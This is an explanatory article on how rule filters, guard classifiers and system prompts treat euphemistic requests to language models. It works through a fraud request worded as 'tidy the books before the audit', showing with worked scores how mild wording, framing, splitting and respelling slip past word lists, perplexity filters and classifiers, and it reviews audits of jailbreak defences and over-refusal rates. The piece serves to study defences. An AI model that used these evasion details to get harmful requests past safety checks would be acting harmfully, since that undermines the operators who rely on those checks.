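# How rule filters, guard classifiers and system prompts handle euphemistic requests to language models

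## What a euphemistic request is, and where the three defences act

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People sometimes ask these assistants for help with fraud, violence or other harm, so the companies that operate them add defences, of which three kinds are common. A rule filter applies fixed word lists, patterns, templates or numerical thresholds. A guard classifier is a separate trained model that labels a request or a response as safe or unsafe. A system-prompt safeguard is a set of safety instructions the operator places in the model's context before the user's request.

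A euphemistic request names a harmful aim in mild or indirect words. An employee who types "help me falsify the accounts before the audit" states the aim openly. If the employee instead types "help me tidy the books before the audit", this may be the same request for fraud, or it may come from someone who only wants the ledger in order before the auditors arrive. A filter that receives only the sentence has to treat both people alike.

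### Euphemism

The word "euphemism" comes from the Greek for "well" and "speaking". Jing-Schmidt's handbook entry *Euphemism* collects definitions that differ mainly in the motive they attribute to the speaker. The linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge stress the wish to avoid losing face or giving offence, while William Lutz stresses the wish to avoid an unpleasant reality. In all the definitions, a milder expression replaces a harsher and more exact one.

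Politeness is only one reason to use a euphemism. *Euphemism and Language Change* (Burridge, 2012) lists at least six purposes, including amusement and group solidarity, and calls euphemisms used to mislead "underhand". An example is the medical phrase "substantive negative patient care outcome", meaning death. *Searching for PETs* (Lee, Gavidia and colleagues, 2022) gives a political example, "enhanced interrogation techniques" for torture. A request to "tidy" accounts is also underhand if it means forging them.

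Researchers in language processing use a similar definition, but add that a euphemism keeps the intended meaning of the harsh or taboo expression it softens, as when an employer says that a worker was "let go" (Biyik, Barak and colleagues, 2026, *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*). This matters for requests because a euphemistic request helps the person making it only if the assistant still understands what they want.

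Euphemisms measurably soften sentences. In *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a language model trained to rate sentiment and offensiveness to score sentences containing euphemisms, then replaced each euphemism with its literal meaning ("low-income kids" became "poor kids") and scored them again. The negative sentiment score rose by 54.6 per cent on average and the offensiveness score by 30 per cent, both relative to the starting value. A word with an openly harmful connotation, such as "falsify", is a triggering cue, which a defence may react to whatever the speaker intends, and a euphemism removes that cue from the sentence.

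Euphemisms are often vaguer than the words they replace, though some are not vague at all. Lee, Shode and colleagues (2023), in *FEED PETs*, asked six annotators with linguistic training to paraphrase euphemisms more directly. The annotators replaced "passed away" with "died" or "dead", but their answers for "freedom fighters" ranged from "reformers" to "terrorists". The researchers scored how similar the paraphrases were, settled borderline cases by hand, and classed 408 of the 1,383 euphemistic examples as vague. The figure is rough because they labelled one example of each term in each sense and applied that label to the others. "Tidy the books" would probably count as vague, since it could mean "sort", "correct" or "forge".

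### Terms that are only sometimes euphemistic

"Tidy the books" can be an honest request, and other euphemisms also have literal uses. "Between jobs" is a euphemism for unemployed, but it is literal when a voter must choose between jobs and the environment. "Disabled" can be a euphemism when applied to a veteran, but not when applied to a firewall. Gavidia and colleagues call such expressions potentially euphemistic terms because they are euphemistic in some sentences and literal in others.

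To study them, the team compiled 184 such terms and searched the American part of a large corpus of web English for sentences that contained them. They kept at most 30 sentences per term in each sense, which left 1,965 samples covering 129 terms. Of these, 58 appeared in both senses and 71 only in the euphemistic one, though those 71 may still have literal uses that the samples don't include.

People do not fully agree on the labels either. When graduate students in language processing marked 500 of the sentences as euphemistic or not, average agreement was 71.74 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.415. It is defined as

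α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Part of the trouble lay with what the researchers call commonly accepted terms. "Venereal disease" began as a softening, and many people now hear it as simply the name of the thing. Any experiment on euphemistic requests inherits this difficulty, because somebody first has to decide which requests are euphemistic.

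The status of a term also changes with time. Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, write that a euphemism usually becomes conventional, picks up the taboo of its subject and is replaced by a new euphemism. The psychologist Steven Pinker named this the euphemism treadmill. According to Burridge, "geriatric" began as a neutral description in the 1920s and was a term of contempt in everyday speech by the 1960s.

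Researchers disagree about why euphemisms get replaced. Burridge attributes the turnover to contamination, in which a word's bad associations drive out its good ones. Matthew McGlone, Gary Beck and Abigail Pfiester argued in 2006 that familiarity instead makes a euphemism less noticeable, and they attributed the turnover to changes in the thing itself, such as the successive designs of the toilet. Burridge replies that old words normally survive new technology. Cars still have dashboards, for example, though the word once meant the board that kept mud off a coach driver.

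Both accounts have to accommodate euphemisms that last, such as "pass away", which has been in use since the 14th century and is still polite. The entries in a list of euphemisms therefore go out of date at different rates. Lee, Shode and colleagues judge dictionary-based approaches ineffective because such lists go out of date. In accounting, "cook the books" is as figurative as "tidy the books", but few English speakers would now take it to mean anything but fraud. Euphemisms also vary by culture. Biyik and colleagues found no functional equivalent in Turkish for "the birds and the bees", so a list made for one language may have little to match in another.

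### Coded terms, framing, splitting and altered spelling

Several other ways of wording a request resemble euphemism, and studies often mix them.

A coded term, or dogwhistle, looks neutral to most readers and carries a hostile meaning for some. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, give the example of "cosmopolitan", which many people take to mean "worldly" and which some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". The speaker can plausibly deny the hostile meaning by pointing to the literal one. Unlike a euphemism such as "passed away", which the speaker expects every listener to understand, a dogwhistle loses its use once everybody understands it. Some dogwhistles signal only which group the speaker belongs to. The ones that matter for requests add a second meaning, which an assistant can act on only if it knows the term.

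Researchers disagree about whether code words count as euphemisms. Burridge counts drug slang among the underhand euphemisms. In *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task*, Lee, Feldman and Peng (2022) exclude code words from their working definition but note that other researchers include them. A paper on "euphemism detection" may therefore be about street names for drugs, and its results may not apply to a sentence like "tidy the books", in which every word has its ordinary meaning.

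Contextual framing puts a story, a role or a stated purpose around a harmful request without changing its aim. The request to falsify accounts might come as dialogue for a novel or as material for a course on fraud detection, though novelists and auditors can also have honest reasons to ask for such things. Removing the frame leaves the explicit request. A euphemism has no such frame to remove, because the mild words are the request. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026) propose a defence against contextual framing in *SRD-GUARD* and observe that no clear linguistic boundary separates a disguise from honest context.

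A user can also split a request over several turns of a conversation. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes some methods that break a harmful question into less harmful parts and others that start with innocent topics and gradually move towards the harmful one. Each message may then be mild on its own, because the harm comes from the messages taken together.

Altered spelling and encoding change the characters. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of Chinese online reviews, uses "coded language" only for this kind of deliberate disguise by sound, spelling or symbol. That definition excludes jargon and dialect, even when outsiders can't understand them. Research on dogwhistles uses "coded" in a different sense. The popular label "algospeak" is broader and covers wording that people use to get past automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025) includes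 both "seggs", a respelling of "sex", and "unalive", a substitute word for killing or dying.

Semantic packaging is the umbrella term for euphemism, coded terms and contextual framing, all of which keep the text fluent and the aim of the request unchanged. "Unalive" is an example, but the respelling "seggs" is not. The term also excludes splitting a request, because no single message contains the whole aim, and encoding, because the text is no longer ordinary prose. Published categories often mix semantic packaging with these other methods. The *SoK* survey puts word substitution, the breaking up of requests, translation into less common languages and encryption into one class of "implicit" attacks. The success rate for that whole class is therefore weak evidence of how well euphemism works.

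### The path of one request

Many deployed assistants surround the model with checks, which vary by product. The *SoK* survey calls the external checks guardrails and sorts them by when they run (before, during or after the model's processing) and by how much text they examine (single words, whole messages or whole conversations). A request such as "Help me tidy the books before the audit" might pass through four stages.

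The rule filter comes first and compares the request's characters with its patterns. "Falsify the accounts" could well be on its list of banned phrases. But the filter lets this request through because "tidy", "books" and "audit" are ordinary office words, and blocking them would make the filter useless to any accountant.

Next, a guard classifier on the input reads the whole sentence, and in some systems the earlier turns as well, and returns a label or a score. Because it has learned from examples, it can weigh details in combination, such as tidying that has to happen before an audit. It normally has no access to the company's ledger or the user's reasons, and it runs before the model has written an answer.

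The main model then receives the operator's system prompt, the conversation so far and the request, all as one text. If the user mentioned earlier that some invoices must not come to the auditor's attention, that remark is in the context. Unlike a plain filter or classifier, the model can also ask the user what "tidy" means.

Last, a guard classifier on the output checks the model's reply, often together with the request. A mild request can lead to either a harmless reply about matching receipts to bank statements or an explicit one about backdating invoices.

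The survey states formally what it takes for an attack to get past a guardrail. Let X be the text that the guardrail inspects, either the request or the reply, let R be the model's reply and let G be the harmful objective. The attack succeeds only if

Assess(X) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true.

A euphemistic request succeeds only if the guardrail lets the text pass and the model produces something that a judge counts as meeting the harmful objective. If there are several checks in a row, each must return "allow".

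Two safeguards act at the main model, refusal training and the system prompt, and studies do not always distinguish them. In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters before release so that it declines harmful requests, and this tendency remains when the system prompt is empty. The system prompt is text that an operator can rewrite in minutes, and two companies that rent the same model can give it different instructions. *SRD-GUARD* makes a related distinction between training, which it describes as costly, and defences that work on the input and usually need no retraining.

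An evaluator can separate the effect of the system prompt from that of training by sending the same requests to the same model with and without the safety instructions. Refusals without the instructions come from training, and the difference in refusals between the two runs is the effect of the prompt. A single refusal rate for a finished product combines both effects.

### Four measures

Suppose an evaluator sends 300 requests to a system with one guard classifier in front of a model. Of these requests, 100 are harmful and 200 are harmless. Fifty of the harmless ones closely resemble harmful requests, such as a trainee auditor's question about how people falsify accounts.

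| Requests | Total | Classifier flags | Classifier passes, model declines | Classifier passes, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless, ordinary | 150 | 2 | 1 | 147 |
| Harmless, resembling harmful | 50 | 8 | 7 | 35 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that a defence flags. This classifier flags 70 out of 100, so its detection rate is 70 per cent. Some papers instead report the share that gets through, which is 30 per cent here.

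The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful answer. It is 12 per cent if all 12 answers are harmful, but someone has to judge whether they are. If 3 were vague or useless, the rate would be 9 per cent. The classifier missed 30 per cent of the attacks, but the attack success rate is at most 12 per cent because the model declined 18 of the 30 requests that the classifier missed. A detection rate from one study therefore cannot be compared with an attack success rate from another.

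The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence flags, here 10 out of 200, or 5 per cent. At this rate, most flagged requests could be harmless in ordinary use, where harmful requests may be rare. If one request in a thousand were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the classifier would correctly flag about 70 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The system refused 15 of the 50 lookalikes, or 30 per cent. Seven of those refusals came from the model, so they do not count towards the classifier's false positive rate. Across all 200 harmless requests, the system refused 18, or 9 per cent. The same system produced both percentages, so the measured rate depends on the choice of harmless requests as well as on the defence.

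"Help me tidy the books before the audit" could be a harmful or a harmless request, depending on who is asking. If an evaluator includes it only as a harmful request, a defence that blocks every mention of books and audits will get full marks for it. To show that this defence also blocks honest users, the test must include the sentence as a harmless request too.

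## Rule and template filters

A typical rule filter cleans up the text, searches it for listed words and patterns, compares it with stored examples of attacks, adds up the results and checks the total against a threshold. Most published measurements of these filters concern prompt injection, in which a message or document contains instructions meant to override the operator's own. They are still relevant to euphemism, because in both cases the result depends on whether the attacker uses wording that the filter's author anticipated.

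### From message to decision

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a customer-support chatbot that first normalises each message. It converts unusual versions of a character to the standard one, collapses extra spaces and decodes passages in Base64 or URL encoding, two ways of writing text as other characters. This reverses some kinds of disguise but leaves "tidy the books" unchanged, because nothing in that phrase is misspelled or encoded.

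The filter then searches the cleaned text for signatures of known attacks. Some signatures are regular expressions, which can each match many variants of a string, such as "falsify", "falsified" and "falsifying". Others are proximity rules, which match only when two words occur close together, such as "falsify" within five words of "accounts". Depending on the confidence of the match, the filter flags the message and passes it on, replaces the matching words with a neutral placeholder, or blocks the message.

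Template filters can match a message to a stored phrase despite small changes of wording. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) adapts the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two sequences. The filter stores 187 attack phrases and 15 groups of synonyms. It finds the stretch of the message that best fits each phrase, scoring 3 points for an identical word, 2 for a synonym and -1 for a mismatch or a gap. It flags the message if the normalised score exceeds 0.6.

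Suppose an operator used this method against fraud, with "falsify the accounts before the audit" as a stored phrase and "books" listed as a synonym of "accounts". A perfect match of all six words scores 18 points. The euphemistic request contains "the books before the audit", which scores 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14 points, or 0.78 of the maximum, so the filter flags it. But the honest request "check the accounts before the audit" scores higher, with 15 points, or 0.83, because the matching words are the harmless ones.

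### Scoring the accounts request by hand

In *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, Onitiju and Vakilinia (March 2026) present a framework that computes eight features of a request, and they give formulas for adding and thresholding them.

| Feature | Value for a given request |
|---|---|
| R, role impersonation | highest similarity to any stored persona prompt |
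| H, hypothetical language | matches of hypothetical markers ÷ number of words |
| O, obfuscation | disguise techniques found ÷ techniques checked |
| PE, privilege escalation | number of distinct patterns found |
| MA, multi-agent | 1 if the request stages a conversation between characters, otherwise 0 |
| SB, semantic bypass | weighted matches of justifying phrases ÷ number of words |
| U, urgency | log(1 + number of urgency phrases found) |
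| EV, ethics violation | number of distinct openly unethical phrases found |

Seven of these are match counts or simple functions of them. For R, a small language model turns each text into a vector, and the filter measures how closely the request's vector matches the direction of the vector for a stored prompt that tells the assistant to play a character without rules.

The framework then computes a total for each category of attack:

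T(C, P) = Σ λ(C, f) × φ(f, P), summed over the features f,

where φ(f, P) is the value of feature f for prompt P and λ(C, f) is the weight of that feature in category C. Onitiju and Vakilinia chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 on 2,000 validation prompts. The filter picks the category with the highest total and flags the request if that total reaches the category's threshold.

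The paper does not print its list of unethical phrases. Suppose the list includes "falsify the accounts", neither version of the accounts request matches any other list, and both have a similarity R of 0.10 to the nearest persona prompt. The totals are then as follows.

| Category | Total | Threshold | "Help me falsify the accounts before the audit" | "Help me tidy the books before the audit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
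| Role impersonation | 0.70 R + 0.30 EV | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Logic subversion | 0.50 H + 0.20 MA + 0.30 SB | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Obfuscation | O | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Privilege escalation | PE | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Social engineering | U | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The filter lets both requests through. The open request's one listed phrase adds 0.30 to its score. A second, such as "deceive the auditors", would bring the score to 0.67, above the threshold. The euphemistic request stays at 0.07 no matter how many openly unethical phrases the operator adds to the list.

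Some of the other thresholds are easy to reach by accident. If the urgency list contained "before the audit", U would be log 2, or about 0.69, and the filter would flag both requests, along with any bookkeeper's request that used the phrase. One of the three obfuscation checks matches any word of three or more capital letters, so a request that mentions the IRS, the American tax authority, gets an O of one third, above the 0.30 threshold.

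Logic subversion has the opposite problem. Without a staged conversation or a justifying phrase, the total reaches 0.45 only if nine words in ten are hypothetical markers. Onitiju and Vakilinia nevertheless report detecting 82 per cent of logic-subversion attacks. Either the software rescales the features further, or the detections came from other layers of the framework, which include a toxicity classifier. The overall figures, 83 per cent detection with 5 per cent false positives, are therefore weak evidence of how well the counting rules work.

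They are also weak evidence about euphemism. None of the framework's six attack categories consists of mild wording. The semantic-bypass feature sounds closest, but it counts phrases that justify a request. It may catch someone who says the forged accounts are for a training course, but "tidy the books" contains no such phrase.

### Where rules work well

Pattern matching is fast. In the chatbot that Ahmed and colleagues tested, it took a median of 2.1 milliseconds, while the classifier behind it took 18.4. The saving matters more to an operator with heavy traffic than to a single user, since the main model typically takes 300 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer.

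Rules are also easy to audit. An operator can see which pattern caused a match, so they can explain to a customer why the filter blocked a message and correct the pattern the same day. Anyone with the word lists can recompute a score by hand, as above.

Rule filters can catch nearly all attacks that use the wording they were written to match. Munirathinam tested 26 detectors, built mainly on regular expressions, on 1,000 prompt injections that mostly gave direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. The detectors caught 978. On a different set of 60 attacks, most of them paraphrases, the same detectors caught only one, though they raised no false alarms on that set's 56 harmless prompts.

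Adding the template comparison raised detection from 1 in 60 to 14 in 60. It also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 (0.9 to 3.8 per cent) on a separate collection of 339 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with attacks. In a small trial, detection fell from 19 of 20 attacks to none when the attacks were written with knowledge of the scoring table.

Another test, on the AgentHarm benchmark of tasks for AI agents, is closer to the accounts request because it concerns harmful tasks instead of attempts to override instructions. The detectors flagged 44 of 176 harmful tasks and 56 of 176 harmless ones. Munirathinam points out that the rules were never meant to detect what the benchmark measures. That is a fair defence of the rules, but it also means that an operator cannot rely on a prompt injection filter to recognise fraud.

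Unfamiliar wording remained a problem even with a classifier behind the rules. Ahmed and colleagues examined the 32 test attacks that got through every layer of their system. They attributed 12 of them to new phrasing that matched no signature and scored too low on the classifier to be flagged.

### Adding the euphemism to the list

An operator who learns that people use "tidy the books" to ask for fraud can add the phrase to the blocklist. If 1,000 users a month write the phrase and 10 of them want forged accounts, the new rule blocks the other 990 users along with those 10.

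A narrower rule, such as one that requires both "tidy" and "audit", does not help much because honest bookkeepers often tidy their books before an audit. A rule that matches "falsify the accounts" works better because few people type that phrase innocently, apart from auditing students and others who have to discuss fraud.

Censors on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, have faced the same difficulty at scale. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) describes earlier work by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues, who wrote an algorithm that replaced censored keywords with homophones. The replacements produced many false positives for the censors, which made the banned conversations hard to find. According to *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020), the method could also keep posts online longer. Although homophones are not euphemisms, a censor who adds either to a blocklist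 also catches people who use the words in their ordinary sense.

Many people who reword their messages mean no harm. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) records substitutions, such as "alphabet mafia" for the LGBTQ+ community, by users who expected the video platform to suppress ordinary subjects. A substitute word is therefore poor evidence of harmful intent, even when it has no other common use. If a platform added such terms to its list, it would again restrict the people who adopted them to get around the first list.

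### How users and regulators treat word lists

The most detailed record of what happens after a ban comes from Instagram, which blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and attached warnings to others. *#thyghgapp* (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to variants of the restricted tags. According to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*, 17 restricted tags had an average of almost 40 variants each, and the variants drew 15 per cent more comments and 30 per cent more likes than the originals. The researchers did not claim that the restrictions caused the increase.

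*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's own account of the study, reports that posts under the variant tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community did. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations. Many of the variants were simple respellings that a filter with good normalisation might have matched to the original tags, so the study is probably better evidence about altered spelling than about euphemism.

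Rewording a message can also stop readers from understanding it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) disguised 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways at five strengths, making 700 items. They asked language models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words. Hiding half the statements from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, took about 2.7 code words per sentence, or 4.4 paraphrased words. But with just one unfamiliar code word, the model recovered the original in only 40 per cent of cases.

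That experiment used language models in place of human readers and did not test a word list. A filter misses a phrase once the sender replaces the one word the list matches, so a sender who only has to evade a list can keep the rest of the sentence clear. An established euphemism loses even less clarity, because readers already know it.

Regulators rely on word lists despite these weaknesses. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires providers to check user input using keywords, classification models and other methods, and to publish rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. For models that run on a user's own device, it calls for keyword libraries or similar technology to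 review the generated text.

Under an annex marked "for reference", the library should hold at least 10,000 keywords, and the provider should update it at least once a week. Each of eight political and public-order risks, such as incitement to subvert state power, needs at least 200 keywords, and each of nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. These minimums total 2,500, so the provider chooses most of the list. Falsified accounts would probably fall under the standard's category of commercial violations, for which the annex sets no minimum.

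Weekly updates can help with new coded terms, which a provider can add once it learns of them. They do little for a phrase such as "tidy the books", which the provider may be unable to block even if it knows what the phrase can mean. The annex also limits how much a provider can block. In its tests, a model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer, and the second group includes questions about ethnicity, history, gender and health.

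These provisions have modest legal force, since the catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the document as a recommended standard. An earlier Chinese technical document, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave the keyword library its own section among the requirements, but the details are now in the reference annex. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), CSET questions how closely companies will follow such standards while racing to release new models. The standard includes no measurements of how much harmful text a library of 10,000 words catches.

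Outsiders can rarely tell which chatbots use word lists. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked chatbots from several countries about political figures and sorted the refusals by form. Some were errors from the provider's server and others were prewritten messages, which suggests a check outside the model, but either a word list or a classifier could have triggered them.

### Perplexity filtering

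A filter can also apply a numerical threshold without any list of words. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give it as

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all n tokens and P is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. If every token had a probability of 1 in 2,000, it would be 2,000.

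Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed the perplexity filter against attacks such as GCG, in which a program searches for a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. These strings are usually gibberish, and nearly 90 per cent of those Alon and Kamfonas measured had a perplexity above 1,000. They acknowledged that the method fails on prompts written by people.

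The perplexity formula averages over all the tokens in a sentence, so one unusual word has little effect. "Help me tidy the books before the audit" is an ordinary sentence, and so is the version with "falsify the accounts". If one word in an eight-token sentence becomes ten times less probable, the perplexity rises by a factor of 10 to the power 1/8, or about a third, so a sentence at 20 moves to roughly 27. Any threshold low enough to catch that sentence would also catch a great deal of normal prose.

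### The "Breaking the Assumptions" audit

In an August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested six input-side defences, including perplexity filtering. They ran six open-weight models locally, without the extra moderation of a commercial service. The models were Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, Granite 4.1, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6, and had between 14 and 35 billion parameters. The 100 attack prompts came from more than 40 public sources, with some of the team's own added, and the audit produced 13,800 records.

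The prompts are fluent, as euphemistic requests are, but most of them work by contextual framing (role-play, personas and hypothetical scenarios). The corpus also includes some paraphrased requests, but the team reports success by model and by defence, not by type of prompt, so the audit gives no separate success rate for mild wording. Several of the defences also work very differently from word rules. Three apply a fixed transformation to the prompt and take a vote over the results, and a fourth, Erase-and-Check, deletes text and leaves the decision to a safety filter.

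The team wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what its failure would look like before examining the results. A guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, then labelled each answer as harmful or not, and three people checked a subset of the labels. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the single-turn prompts. The mean covers all six models.

| Defence | Method | Mean | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
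|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.33 | 24 | 56 |
| SmoothLLM | swaps characters at random in ten copies, then takes a majority vote | 15.17 | 38 | 49 |
| Erase-and-Check | deletes text from the end and checks what remains | 13.16 | 20 | 43 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | masks 30 per cent of the tokens in seven copies, has the model fill the gaps, then votes | 10.66 | 36 | 28 |
| Semantic Smoothing | rewords the prompt in seven copies without changing its meaning, then votes | 16.00 | 32 | 62.5 |
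| Perplexity filtering | flags improbable text | 11.53 | 11 | 52 |

Without any defence, the other four models refused all 100 prompts, so nearly all the successes came from Phi-4 and Granite, and adding a defence could not improve the other models' results. With the single-turn defences, the mean success rate ranged from 10.66 to 16.00 per cent, compared with 13.33 per cent without a defence.

These failures are consistent with the assumptions behind each defence. SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check are designed for attacks that place a fragile or separate string at the end of the prompt, and a role-play scenario has no such string. Erase-and-Check gave the same mean success rate whether it deleted 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the text. Semantic Smoothing preserves a prompt's meaning, which is the harmful part of these attacks. Self-Denoised Smoothing uses a model to restore missing words, and the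 most natural way to complete a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play.

Differences between individual cells need more caution. The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, so it should not have changed the success rates. Yet the rate for Phi-4 fell from 24 to 11 per cent, and the rate for Gemma rose from 0 to 5. The team also reports that a token-ratio heuristic filtered 803 of the same records, which is hard to reconcile with zero detections. That filtering might explain the fall for Phi-4, but it cannot create new successes, so the rise for Gemma presumably reflects variation between runs or errors by the judge.

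The same doubt applies to the audit's most striking result, the rise from 24 to 38 per cent when SmoothLLM was applied to Phi-4. Its p-value is about 0.03, uncorrected for the 30 combinations of model and defence, and chance could easily produce one or two such results among that many. The fall from 56 to 28 per cent for Granite under Self-Denoised Smoothing has much stronger statistical support, with a p-value below 0.001. However, Phi-4's rate rose under the same defence, so an operator could not count on the benefit with a different model.

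The sixth defence, a sequential monitor, faced attacks split over four turns. After each turn i it updated a running total,

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is positive if the turn looks more like an attack than like ordinary conversation and negative otherwise. The monitor raised an alarm when the total reached a threshold. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526, or 42.10 per cent, ended in a harmful answer, and the monitor flagged 306 of those. It also flagged 523 of the 3,474 conversations that produced no harmful answer. Pratap and colleagues call these false positives, but a failed attack is still an attack, so the figure of 15.1 per cent does not show how often the monitor would disturb honest users.

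The audit did not include a run of the split attacks without a defence, so it is unclear from the 42.10 per cent whether the monitor reduced their success at all. A keyword scorer computed ℓᵢ in half of the conversations, and a language model computed it in the other half. The keyword half would have been the audit's most direct test of a word list, but the published detection rate combines both halves. Pratap and colleagues observe that a keyword scorer can fail only by not flagging a request that the attacker has paraphrased.

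## Guard classifiers

The developer of a guard classifier trains it on examples of harmful and harmless text, from which it learns which features are associated with harm. Unlike a filter that relies on a list of phrases, it can therefore flag a sentence that nobody listed. Whether it flags "help me tidy the books before the audit" depends partly on the training examples and partly on where the developer sets the cut-off for flagging.

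### How developers build a guard

A guard's developer first decides what counts as harm. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard with 14 harm categories. A request to forge accounts would count as non-violent crime, which includes fraud, and perhaps also as "unethical conduct", which includes professional misconduct. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares guards, some of which have only 4 categories and one of which has 23. If a guard's categories don't cover fraud, its training does little to make it flag either version of the accounts request.

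GLiGuard's developers took the training labels "safe" and "unsafe" from WildGuardTrain, a public dataset. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, assign each unsafe example a harm category and each unsafe prompt one of 11 attack strategies. Euphemistic prompts can be labelled under one of these strategies, "policy evasion", which covers subtle rephrasing meant to get past a filter. But the developers marked every "safe" example as benign without having GPT-4.1 check it. If a euphemism misled whoever first labelled the dataset, the guard learned from that example that such wording is harmless.

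During training, the guard gives each example x a probability p = P(unsafe | x). With a label y of 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the usual loss is

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

For an unsafe example, a p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a p of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program adjusts the guard's parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss over all examples. After training, the guard computes p for each new text and flags the text if p reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 for GLiGuard.

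Under this loss, the best a guard can do with an ambiguous sentence is estimate how often its senders want something harmful. Suppose many people send the same words and a share q of them want something harmful. If each copy is labeled by what its sender wanted, the average loss is lowest when p equals q. In the blocklist example above, 10 of the 1,000 users who asked for help tidying their books wanted forged accounts, so the best value of p for that sentence is 0.01. A perfectly trained guard with an ordinary threshold would therefore let the request through.

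Annotators label texts without knowing who sent them, so the probability a guard classifier outputs is closer to an estimate of how suspicious an annotator would find the text.

### The accounts request under word weights

The simplest guards give every word a weight. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes one built to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. The program lowercases the message, removes punctuation and very common words, and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so "accounts" becomes "account". It then computes a TF-IDF value for each word, which is high if the word is frequent in the message but rare in the whole collection of messages. A linear classifier multiplies these values by learned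 weights and adds up the results.

Rao and colleagues use a version that outputs only a class. A close relative, logistic regression, outputs a probability:

s = b + Σ wᵢ xᵢ

P(unsafe | x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

where xᵢ is the TF-IDF value of word i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The table uses invented weights for a guard that detects fraud, with b = −2.0. To keep the sums short, every word that appears has a TF-IDF value of 1.

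| Request | Word weights | s | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me falsify the accounts before the audit" | help 0.1, falsify 3.2, account 0.3, audit 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| "Help me tidy the books before the audit" | help 0.1, tidy −0.8, book −0.4, audit 0.2 | −2.9 | 0.05 |
| "How do people falsify accounts before an audit?" | people 0, falsify 3.2, account 0.3, audit 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the open request and passes the euphemistic one. It also flags the third question, which a trainee auditor might ask.

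Replacing "falsify" with "tidy" lowers s by 4.0. Removing "falsify" accounts for 3.2 of that, and the other 0.8 comes from "tidy", which has a negative weight because it mostly appears in innocent examples. Replacing "accounts" with "books" lowers s by another 0.7. A mild word can therefore hide the harm and also count as evidence that the request is harmless.

The operator could lower the threshold to 0.05 to catch the euphemism, but the guard would then also flag every message with none of the weighted words, since such a message has s = −2.0 and a probability of 0.12. Retraining with the euphemism labelled unsafe would raise the weights of "tidy" and "book", making the guard more likely to flag messages about tidy bedrooms and library books. A separate weight for the pair "tidy book" would avoid this, but it would work much like a blocklist entry and flag the same honest bookkeepers.

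Rao and colleagues trained their classifier on more than 28,000 prompts and tested it on over 2,000 others. The classifier blocked 96.5 per cent of the attacks and 13 per cent of the harmless prompts. They compared it with ShieldGemma-2B, a guard from Google that is a language model and outputs a verdict. ShieldGemma blocked under 5 per cent of the attacks and about 2 per cent of the harmless prompts.

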